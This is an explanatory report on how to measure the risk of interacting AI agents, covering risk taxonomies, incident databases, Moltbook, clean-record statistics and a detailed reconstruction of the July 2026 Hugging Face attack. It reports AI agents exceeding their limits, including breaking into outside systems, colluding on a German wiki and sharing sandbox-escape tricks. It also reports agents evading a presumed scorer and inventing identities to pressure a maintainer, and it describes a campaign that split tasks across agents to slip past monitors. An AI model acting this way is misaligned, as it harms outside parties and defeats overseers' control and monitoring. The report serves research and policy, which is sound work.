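# What evidence would show how dangerous interactions among many AI agents are

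## What the dispute is about and what would have to be measured

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. It might search a database, run some code or place an order, then use the result to choose its next step. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which this happens, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that several agents read and write. The agents can all run on the same model, so ten copies of one model, each with its own task and record of the work so far, count as ten agents.

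An emergent multi-agent failure is a harmful outcome that arises from interaction among agents and that testing each agent alone would not reveal. In a hypothetical example, twenty hospitals each use an agent to buy medicines on one online marketplace, where every buyer can see recent orders. The agents all have the same sensible instruction to keep two weeks' supply and buy an extra week's worth if there are signs of a shortage. One morning, a delivery of an antibiotic reaches one hospital a day late, and its agent buys an extra week's supply. A second agent treats the unusual order as a sign of shortage and does the same, and the rest follow. By the afternoon, the wholesaler has sold out and the last hospitals to order face a real shortage, although the morning's stock would have covered every hospital's normal needs. An examiner who tested any one of these agents with a late delivery would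 have seen a cautious purchase and passed the agent.

The example is also a cascade, meaning a chain in which one agent's fault or choice causes the same in others.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define "emergent" more strictly, as behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce or explain from the behaviour of its parts. The run on the antibiotic might not qualify, since a good economist could have predicted it from the instructions. The looser definition seems more useful for safety, because the practical concern is whether the tests people actually run would have caught the problem.

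Many failures in groups of agents are not caused by the group. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a practical check, removing the interaction and seeing what happens to the failure. If the failure stays much the same, the group inherited it from a single agent. If it shrinks, interaction amplified it, and if it vanishes, the combination of agents created it. Hiding the hospitals' order book from the agents, for example, stops the run on the antibiotic, but it would not have stopped a single agent from misreading a dose and buying the wrong drug. The check does not work for failures such as collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between agents, so researchers need comparisons that keep the relation in place. Yang and colleagues also point out that interaction does not always increase risk, and that the same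 arrangement of agents can raise or lower it depending on the models and their roles.

### Two answers

The dispute is about whether interactions among AI agents add much to the risk of catastrophe or only produce failures that stay small, visible and repairable.

People who worry about these interactions think that a group of safe agents is often not safe. In the August 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has, and that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same. Because agents act faster than people can step in, such a fault could spread to many of them before anyone stopped it.

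The sceptical view is that these are mostly the familiar faults of single agents and badly run computer systems, and that the familiar remedies work on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, treats the incident as more a systems problem than a problem of the agents' alignment (whether they act on the values and preferences of the people they work for). Recorded Future, in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, warns against inflated claims about such events. If this view is right, failures will keep happening, but engineers will notice them and repair the damage.

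Both sides can accept that groups of agents fail, but they differ over how often and how badly. Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what would count as bad enough. Darius and colleagues offer a usable threshold in their account of systemic risk, which is harm to social values, assets or goods that can affect a large part of a society. A widespread blackout after an error in an AI-run power grid would meet that threshold, but a shortage of one antibiotic in twenty hospitals would not, unless it extended well beyond them.

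### The Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy

The broadest catalogue of what could go wrong comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson also works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three modes, based on the agents' objectives and whether people want the agents to cooperate at all.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which in this set-up they move left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each trained copy followed its own rules correctly, so this is a clear case of a system failing even though its parts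 work acceptably. The researchers caution that such a simple simulation may not reflect real driving.

Conflict is a failure in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The evidence on conflict includes a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. The most advanced models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

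Collusion is cooperation between parties that people want to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. This shows that algorithms can collude outside the laboratory, but those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, so the result can't be used to estimate how much more or less an agent with a language model would collude.

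Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about these failures largely regardless of the agents' exact incentives.

| Risk factor | What it means | An illustration from the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others do not | A trading agent with profit as its goal learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group | Many agents run on a few similar models and so share their flaws |
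| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour undesirable traits | Over simulated generations, some models' populations kept cooperating while others' cooperation declined |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops | In the 2010 "flash crash", US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or use binding commitments to threaten | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system existed to guarantee nuclear retaliation |
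| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or capabilities that no member has | Termites build a mound that no single termite could build |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents open new routes for attack | An attacker splits a harmful job into harmless-looking steps for different models |

The illustrations vary greatly in strength as evidence. Later studies concluded that fast trading algorithms contributed to the flash crash but did not cause it. The Dead Hand did not use modern AI. Hammond and colleagues offer no case study of emergent agency, and say they knew of no case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied the taxonomy in February 2025, most of the dynamics on the list had yet to appear. That has since changed somewhat. Anderson describes three incidents from the year to August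 2026 as cases in which the threats that researchers had warned of became real.

A catalogue of this kind shows that certain failures are possible, but not how much risk they pose. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences are. They list six failure modes for agents inside a single organisation, including errors that spread from agent to agent, "monoculture collapse" (similar models failing on the same input) and a bias towards conformity. They leave out severity because it depends so heavily on what a particular organisation lets its agents do.

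Hammond and colleagues write that understanding how likely and how severe multi-agent risks are will require new methods of detecting when and how they arise, including studies of how well tests and simulations match real use. Later work has filled part of this gap. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the result in its title for teams of agents that pursue an ordinary business goal and aren't designed to get around safety mechanisms. *EAIR* (2026), on the risks of agent interaction inside companies, cites a study that found fifteen kinds of emergent group risk arising with "non-trivial frequency" despite safeguards on the individual agents. These results are evidence against assuming that individually safe agents will be safe as a group. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, since a team can behave worse than its members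 and still do only minor harm.

### From a first fault to recovery

For a minor fault to grow into something society-wide, several things have to go wrong in order. A first fault arises. Other agents already share it, or catch it. Containment fails. The system then does not recover, or recovers too late to prevent the worst of the harm. Each link has a quantity that someone could in principle measure:

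- For the first fault, it is the incident rate: how many incidents occur for a given amount of exposure, which is the agent-to-agent activity in which one could have happened.
- For faults that agents share from the start, it is error correlation, the degree to which agents fail on the same occasions and in the same way, beyond chance.
- For faults that agents catch from one another, it is the reproduction number (R), the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects before it stops, which depends on the adoption probability, the chance that an agent which receives a harmful plan or message acts on it.
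- For containment, it is the share of faults that stop before they reach more agents, through the agents' own resistance or through outside action.
- For recovery, it is the time from the start of a failure until the system works normally again.

In the hospital example, the incident rate would be, say, the number of such runs per million purchases. The agents' errors are correlated because they share an instruction. R is the number of further agents that each panic order sets off. A wholesaler could contain the fault by capping every order at the usual size. Recovery would last until every hospital had its normal stock again.

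Exposure, meaning how much agents interact with each other, deserves more attention than it gets. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents were an exception, and agents working for different people could still interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Without measuring exposure, it is impossible to tell whether a small number of incidents means that interaction is fairly safe or that little of it has happened yet.

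The links can fail together, so a sceptic can't treat them as independent safeguards and count on at least one holding. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agents it watches, the flaw that misleads the agents may well mislead the monitor too, so high error correlation also weakens containment. For this reason, Anderson argues that monitors should always run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family. The speed at which a fault spreads also affects containment. If it passes between agents in seconds, people have little time to contain it, even if they would easily have stopped a slower one.

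Measuring any of this requires testing the assembled system, which developers seldom do. Emergent failures often need time to appear and grow, as Reid's group notes in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). A question-and-answer test will therefore generally miss them, and the evaluator has to run all the agents together, over many rounds, in conditions close to real use. According to Anderson, the reports that developers publish with new models contained almost no such testing in August 2026, only some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for one model and a single simulated business contest between agents.

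### When a result counts as evidence

An observation helps to settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose a laboratory shows that one agent's false belief can spread to five others. The worried side predicted this, but most sceptics would have predicted it too, since they claim that somebody notices and corrects such errors. The demonstration may be very useful to engineers, but it would do little to settle the dispute.

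The measure of how much a result should move people is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. If the worried side gave the laboratory result a 95% chance and the sceptics gave it 90%, the ratio is barely above one. Now suppose that investigators followed a thousand faults in real use and found that fifty had got past every attempt at containment. If the worried side had given a figure that high a 40% chance and the sceptics 4%, the ratio is ten, and a sceptic ought to move a long way. (All of these numbers are made up.)

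This only works if people say beforehand what they expect, and from which agents. If someone expects serious failures only from more capable agents, or only once agents interact routinely, a year without such failures in today's systems is little evidence against their view. That view may be reasonable, but anyone who holds it needs to say how capable the agents must be, and how much the agents must interact, before a year without serious failures would count against it.

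## Incident records from agents that meet in real use

Calculating an incident rate requires defining the event beforehand, counting the cases that fit, and measuring the exposure. Public records of AI incidents usually have a loose definition and an incomplete count, and they almost never include the exposure.

Two reviews by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how much an incident rate depends on which runs are counted. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into outside systems. One incident spanned four runs, so there were six runs in total, or about 1 in 23,500. A fourth incident, a single run, turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in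 69 million, a rate almost three thousand times lower than the first. The rate fell because the wider search included a great many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. In most of those a break-in was presumably never possible, so the first figure is closer to how often models break in when they can.

Neither figure provides much evidence about multi-agent failure. In all four incidents, a single copy of Claude was working in isolation, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. An agent working alone has hardly any opportunity to collude, so it would be a mistake to count these incidents as four chances to collude with no collusion.

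### Who keeps records

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone. Most reports are links to news stories, and editors decide whether a story describes an AI system playing a part in harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. An entry lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and whoever was harmed. Readers can learn whether several agents interacted only from the story itself.

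The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to sort news stories into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. One hazard entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, is based on an article about research into interacting agents, so it records no event. The entry has labels for the industry, the type of harm and the people affected, but none for the number of agents or the exposure.

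Automatic collection also makes the count unreliable. The monitor has at least two entries for one 2026 case in which agents took over a German wiki. The AI-written summary of the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to "spring 2024". The other entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), merges them with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

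Legal duties to report should produce better records, because developers have the logs. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. "Serious" means death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All of these harms have already happened by the time they are reported, so a dangerous interaction that hurts nobody may not count. The wiki case fits none of the categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, which adds that the reports go to authorities and not to the public.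 The attack on Hugging Face was reportable, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, warns that future incidents may not be.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets a higher bar. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must report the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved their internal use of the model, but they do not have to report how many agents took part. State officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

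New York and Illinois have also passed laws with reporting rules, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put an official in charge of designing a process for it (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report as of 30 November.

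The most careful public list of incidents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, now has 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 cases the agent did some of both. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs.

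The figure of 44 reflects what METR selected and what companies disclosed, not how often incidents happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included the 18 it considered most interesting. Companies shared two more anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, and 21 of those were from Anthropic's reports on its own models. A developer that publishes a lot will therefore look worse on this list than one that publishes nothing. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

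| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Is interaction between agents recorded? | Is exposure recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors reviewing | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | Only in the linked stories | No |
| OECD monitor | No one; it draws on the news | An AI label of "incident" or "hazard" | Only in the summary | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious harm of a listed kind | Unknown, as reports are not public | Unknown |
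| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | Not required | Not required |
| METR's list | METR, from its tests, public documents and companies | An agent clearly acting against its user's intention | Not scored | No |

Data on exposure, meaning how often agents meet, has to come from sources other than incident records, and the available data is crude. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and about half of the downloaded agents were for use in unconstrained environments, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). These figures count software rather than interactions, so they include agents that only sort one person's email and never meet another agent.

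### Three cases

The best-known cases differ in whether the agents were in ordinary use or in runs by a developer or evaluator, and in whether a person intended the harm. Both differences matter when calculating any incident rate.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group told Claude that it was a security firm doing defensive testing. It targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group used multiple agents to get around the safeguards. As Anderson describes it, one Claude agent split the campaign into harmless-looking pieces and other Claude agents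 carried them out, so monitoring that looked at each piece missed the whole. The case is good evidence that groups of agents in real use can defeat safeguards built for single agents. Because the agents were under malicious direction, it is poor evidence about how often agents go wrong together when nobody wants them to.

The second case happened in a test in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most of these agents were copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.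 No one had asked the agents to work together, but one left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used these.

AISI catalogued 19 actions, but says that they cluster into a few connected behaviours and come mainly from one sustained line of activity. A database could record the same four days as 19 incidents, 10 incidents or one, depending on how it defines an incident. Only the shared messages and accounts clearly count as interaction between agents. AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions, and says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

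Four outside researchers went looking and found the wiki case. On 4 September 2026 they published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki, with about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer timed questions by searching the web, which they were supposed to read but not write to. In late May they found a way to write to DSEwiki, an old German programming site with 20 edits in the previous decade. They used it to ask for answers, pool results and exchange ways around their restrictions.

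By mid-June the agents were messaging each other directly. When the site's administrator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name started with "ZZZ". On 20 June an agent posted a trick for getting past network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked. Activity almost stopped on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that the company stepped in. They could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing, and think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. No public evidence suggests that a person told the agents to collude.

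The 18,000 posts are hard to turn into a rate of collusion. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports 3,700 distinct names, but the agents chose the names themselves, and one agent may have used several. More importantly, nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had the same task and never touched the wiki. If each name was one agent, nearly all of the agents joined in if 4,000 had the task, but fewer than one in a thousand did if 4 million had it. The posts are consistent with both cases, which would lead to very different conclusions about how readily agents collude.

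It is also unclear how far the incident extended. Fortune (2026) reported that the same agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some of them to solve a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts and that much of the activity had not been independently confirmed.

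None of the three involved agents in ordinary use drifting into harmful coordination on their own, the kind of event the dispute is mostly about. AISI says there is no clear sign outside testing of behaviour like that seen in its test. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers search their own test logs far more thoroughly than anyone searches for incidents elsewhere, and until recently few agents in ordinary use interacted much with each other.

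### Moltbook

The largest public record of agents interacting outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote in the topic communities while people watch.

The number of agents on Moltbook depends on the definition. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts the registered population at about 2.6 million. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) counts 120,811 accounts that had written a post in the site's first 40 days. Any harm on the site would therefore look about twenty times rarer per registered agent than per posting agent. The data sets in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) cover shorter periods.

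| Data set | Period in 2026 | Agents | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 that posted or commented | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January – 28 February | 148,335 | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 120,811 that posted | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Reciprocity is roughly how often an agent has replied to another agent that replied to it. In the figures Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, it ranges from 22% to 60% on human platforms.

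The studies disagree about whether the agents behave socially. Feng and colleagues found a good deal of evidence that they do. In 130 of 189 communities, at least one group of posts followed a recognisable local convention. When posts for a token-trading scheme flooded the site, agents complained, even in communities that the flood had not reached. Threads with early conflict were more likely to have conflict later, which the researchers call contagion. Agents also tended to post more after a well-received post.

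The other three studies found that many agents posted but few responded to others. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of those who wrote a post never returned to the discussion under it. Li and colleagues found that agents' writing hardly changed in response to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, a pattern they call "interaction without influence".

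Some of the disagreement between the findings comes from the measures. Feng and colleagues count a group of similar posts as a norm, but agents that run on similar models with similar instructions would produce similar posts without reading each other's. Conflict might persist in a thread because one comment provokes the next, or because the topic draws hostile comments from every agent that arrives. Posting more after a popular post is also weak evidence of influence, since an agent whose most popular post came early will have made most of its posts after it anyway. The complaints about the token flood are harder to explain away, because the agents were plainly reacting to something that other accounts had done. Overall, the case for sustained mutual influence on Moltbook looks weak, which fits Feng and colleagues' own data, where two thirds of the posts got no comments.

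People also steered the accounts more than the site's reputation suggests. An agent typically joins through OpenClaw, a program that a person installs on their own computer. The person adds Moltbook to it and verifies the account by email and with a post on X. The agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of these files and found six changes over the 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once. Agents ignored mild advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. The people who run the site could therefore change what more than a hundred thousand agents did by editing one file. Each owner could also give an agent private instructions that no data set shows.

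In the token flood of 9 February, 356,389 posts in the scheme's fixed format made up 96% of that day's posts in Feng's data. A cascade of agents copying one another could explain this, but so could thousands of owners telling their agents to collect tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who used their own crawler, date a surge of bulk posting to 11 and 12 February, with at most 148,897 posts a day, and trace it to a change in the site's instructions. Because two research teams with a million posts each describe the same week so differently, the curve should not be used to estimate a reproduction number.

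Moltbook's records also would not show whether an agent read a malicious post and then acted on it on its owner's computer without posting about it. They are therefore better evidence of whether agents converse than of whether they pass on harm.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that somebody did have the exposure, and had seen no failures. There is a standard way to work out what that rules out.

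Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If hospitals' purchasing agents and suppliers' agents complete 30,000 negotiations with no harmful outcome, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outcomes is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At a million negotiations a day, that could still mean up to 100 harmful outcomes a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million negotiations without a harmful outcome. The bound applies only to the agents and conditions observed, so the count has to restart for a new model or marketplace.

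Safety tests are often much smaller than this. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested agents on 20 scenarios and say their sample of normal tasks is too small to detect very rare failures. If an agent does no harm in 20 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is still about 15% by the 3/n rule (the exact figure is 14%).

Agents cause the most trouble for the independence assumption. Suppose the 30,000 negotiations came in 300 batches of 100, and the agents in each batch shared a model, instructions and the day's market news. If those shared conditions fully determine the outcome, each batch fails as a whole or not at all. There were then really 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times weaker. The failures it allows would also come a hundred at a time. For partial dependence, the usual correction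 divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a batch. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 negotiations count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900.

Incidents in real records are not always independent. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of AISI's 122 runs and took unsanctioned action in nine of them, which would suggest a rate of 21% if the runs were independent. But later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so what happened in one run could affect another. Anthropic's four incidents all came from tests built by the same outside partner, with the same kind of set-up mistake.

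Under-reporting also weakens the bound, which becomes 3/(n × d) if observers catch and report only a fraction d of failures. If d is one in ten and we assume the modest dependence above, the hospitals' clean record rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 90, compared with 1 in 10,000 at the start.

Nobody knows d for agents, but there are reasons to think it is well below one. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, one of the four now known. At AISI, the alert came from general security monitoring that picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after the news agency Reuters had reported it. A legal duty to report incidents helps only once a company knows about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that finding incidents is expensive and that probably few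 other developers could run a search of that size.

### Five outages in a week

Records can also make separate events look like one. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused the Microsoft 365 outage.

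Chance produces clusters more often than people expect. If large outages happened independently and averaged one a week (an invented figure), about 0.4% of weeks would have five or more, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17%. An observer would therefore see such a week about every five years, and would probably remember it.

The five outages could also be linked indirectly. If AI tools had just found flaws in widely used software, many organisations might be hurrying to patch them, and hurried patches can break things. This could cause more outages everywhere without any agent affecting another. To call the week a multi-agent failure, an investigator would need to show, beyond the close timing, that agents were active in the affected systems and that either something passed between them or they made the same mistake for the same reason.

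### What a useful record would contain

Most of what is missing would be cheap to write down at the time and is very hard to reconstruct later. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR asked for investigations to cover which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether different copies colluded, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For estimating a rate, a record would need at least these fields:

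- **The event and its boundary.** A definition fixed in advance, and one identifier for each event, so that several news stories about one wiki do not become several incidents. Near-misses belong in the record too.
- **The setting.** Training, testing or ordinary use, and who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has a workable division into one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with nobody in charge.
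- **The agents.** How many there were, on which models and versions, and what instructions, memory or tools they shared. Without this there is no way to correct for dependence.
- **The interaction.** The channel between the agents, how many received the harmful message or plan, how many acted on it, and whether the failure persists in a rerun with the channel closed.
- **Human direction.** Whether a person ordered the harm, set up the conditions for it by mistake, or had no known part in it.
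- **Times and discovery.** When the failure began, when someone noticed, when it stopped, and whether a monitor, a routine search or an outsider found it. The last of these gives a rough idea of how much goes unnoticed.
- **Exposure.** The number of comparable interactions over the same period, including all those in which nothing went wrong.

Companies will probably resist reporting the last field most, because it means logging and counting uneventful activity, and the total can reveal how much business they do. They could report the total in broad bands. Even knowing whether a failure occurred among ten thousand interactions or ten billion would narrow the possible failure rates far more than another well-described incident would.

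## What was counted in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Most incident records omit how many agents were involved and what they communicated to one another. The attack on Hugging Face is an exception because investigators could read nearly all the agents' messages to one another, along with logs of each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 that used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

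The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. Some agents had enough budget to keep trying for days.

Each agent ran in its own sealed-off environment, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store. Agents that got stuck explored the store, noticed traces of other agents, and found that they could leave messages there. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help.

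Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI was not running that check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scorer. This is a clear case of many agents making the same mistake. Some probably picked it up from the board, but others could have made it independently because they had access to the same paper.

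### The counts in time

Wijk and colleagues reconstructed when each agent arrived and what it did. Times are in UTC, and the message counts leave out shared files.

| Time | Event or count |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 3 hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 6 hours after the first message | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
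| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches further batches of agents, and many of them join the board |
| 11 July, early morning | About 20% of the agents on the board are taking part in the attack when one finds a way into Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July, afternoon | Over 90% have taken part |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large fraction of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

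By the end of 13 July, agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the raw record has about 1.2 million entries. Counting entries would make the board look about 17 times as busy as it was.

About 700 of 1,200 agents took part in the attack, or 58%. The figure of over 90% covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. If at least 480 of those joined, then at most about 220 of the other 670 did, or a third. Some of the others had presumably stopped running before the attack began. The 90% figure better measures how established users responded, although some of them may have taken part only briefly.

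The number of agents that could find the board was growing, so the rise in its users from 53 to 76 to about 1,200 could look like an epidemic even if no agent influenced another. Suppose 3% of agents find the board within a day of launch, however many others are already there. A launch of 10,000 agents then produces 300 users, and a second launch of the same size two days later produces 300 more. Fitting a reproduction number to the total would treat these arrivals as infections. To separate them from users who came because of other agents, an analyst needs the size and timing of each launch, and the public doesn't have complete data on either.

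Agents can also do the same thing without copying each other. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and made its own. The logs include what an agent read before it acted, so Wijk and colleagues could often tell copying from coincidence. Researchers studying Moltbook couldn't do this, because the site's data includes only what agents posted.

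The best evidence of influence is the jump on 11 July. After one agent found a way in, a second reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join. New launches can't explain the high participation among the 533 agents, because all of them had already been launched. But many agents seem to have reacted to the same few posts, rather than influence passing from one agent to the next.

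Most of the agents also seem to have joined the attack to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found this motive in 97 of them. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar (an agent could have several motives). The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, the board mainly gave agents a new way to pursue a goal they already had.

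Some agents did cite the group as a reason to continue. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Finding the board and joining the attack

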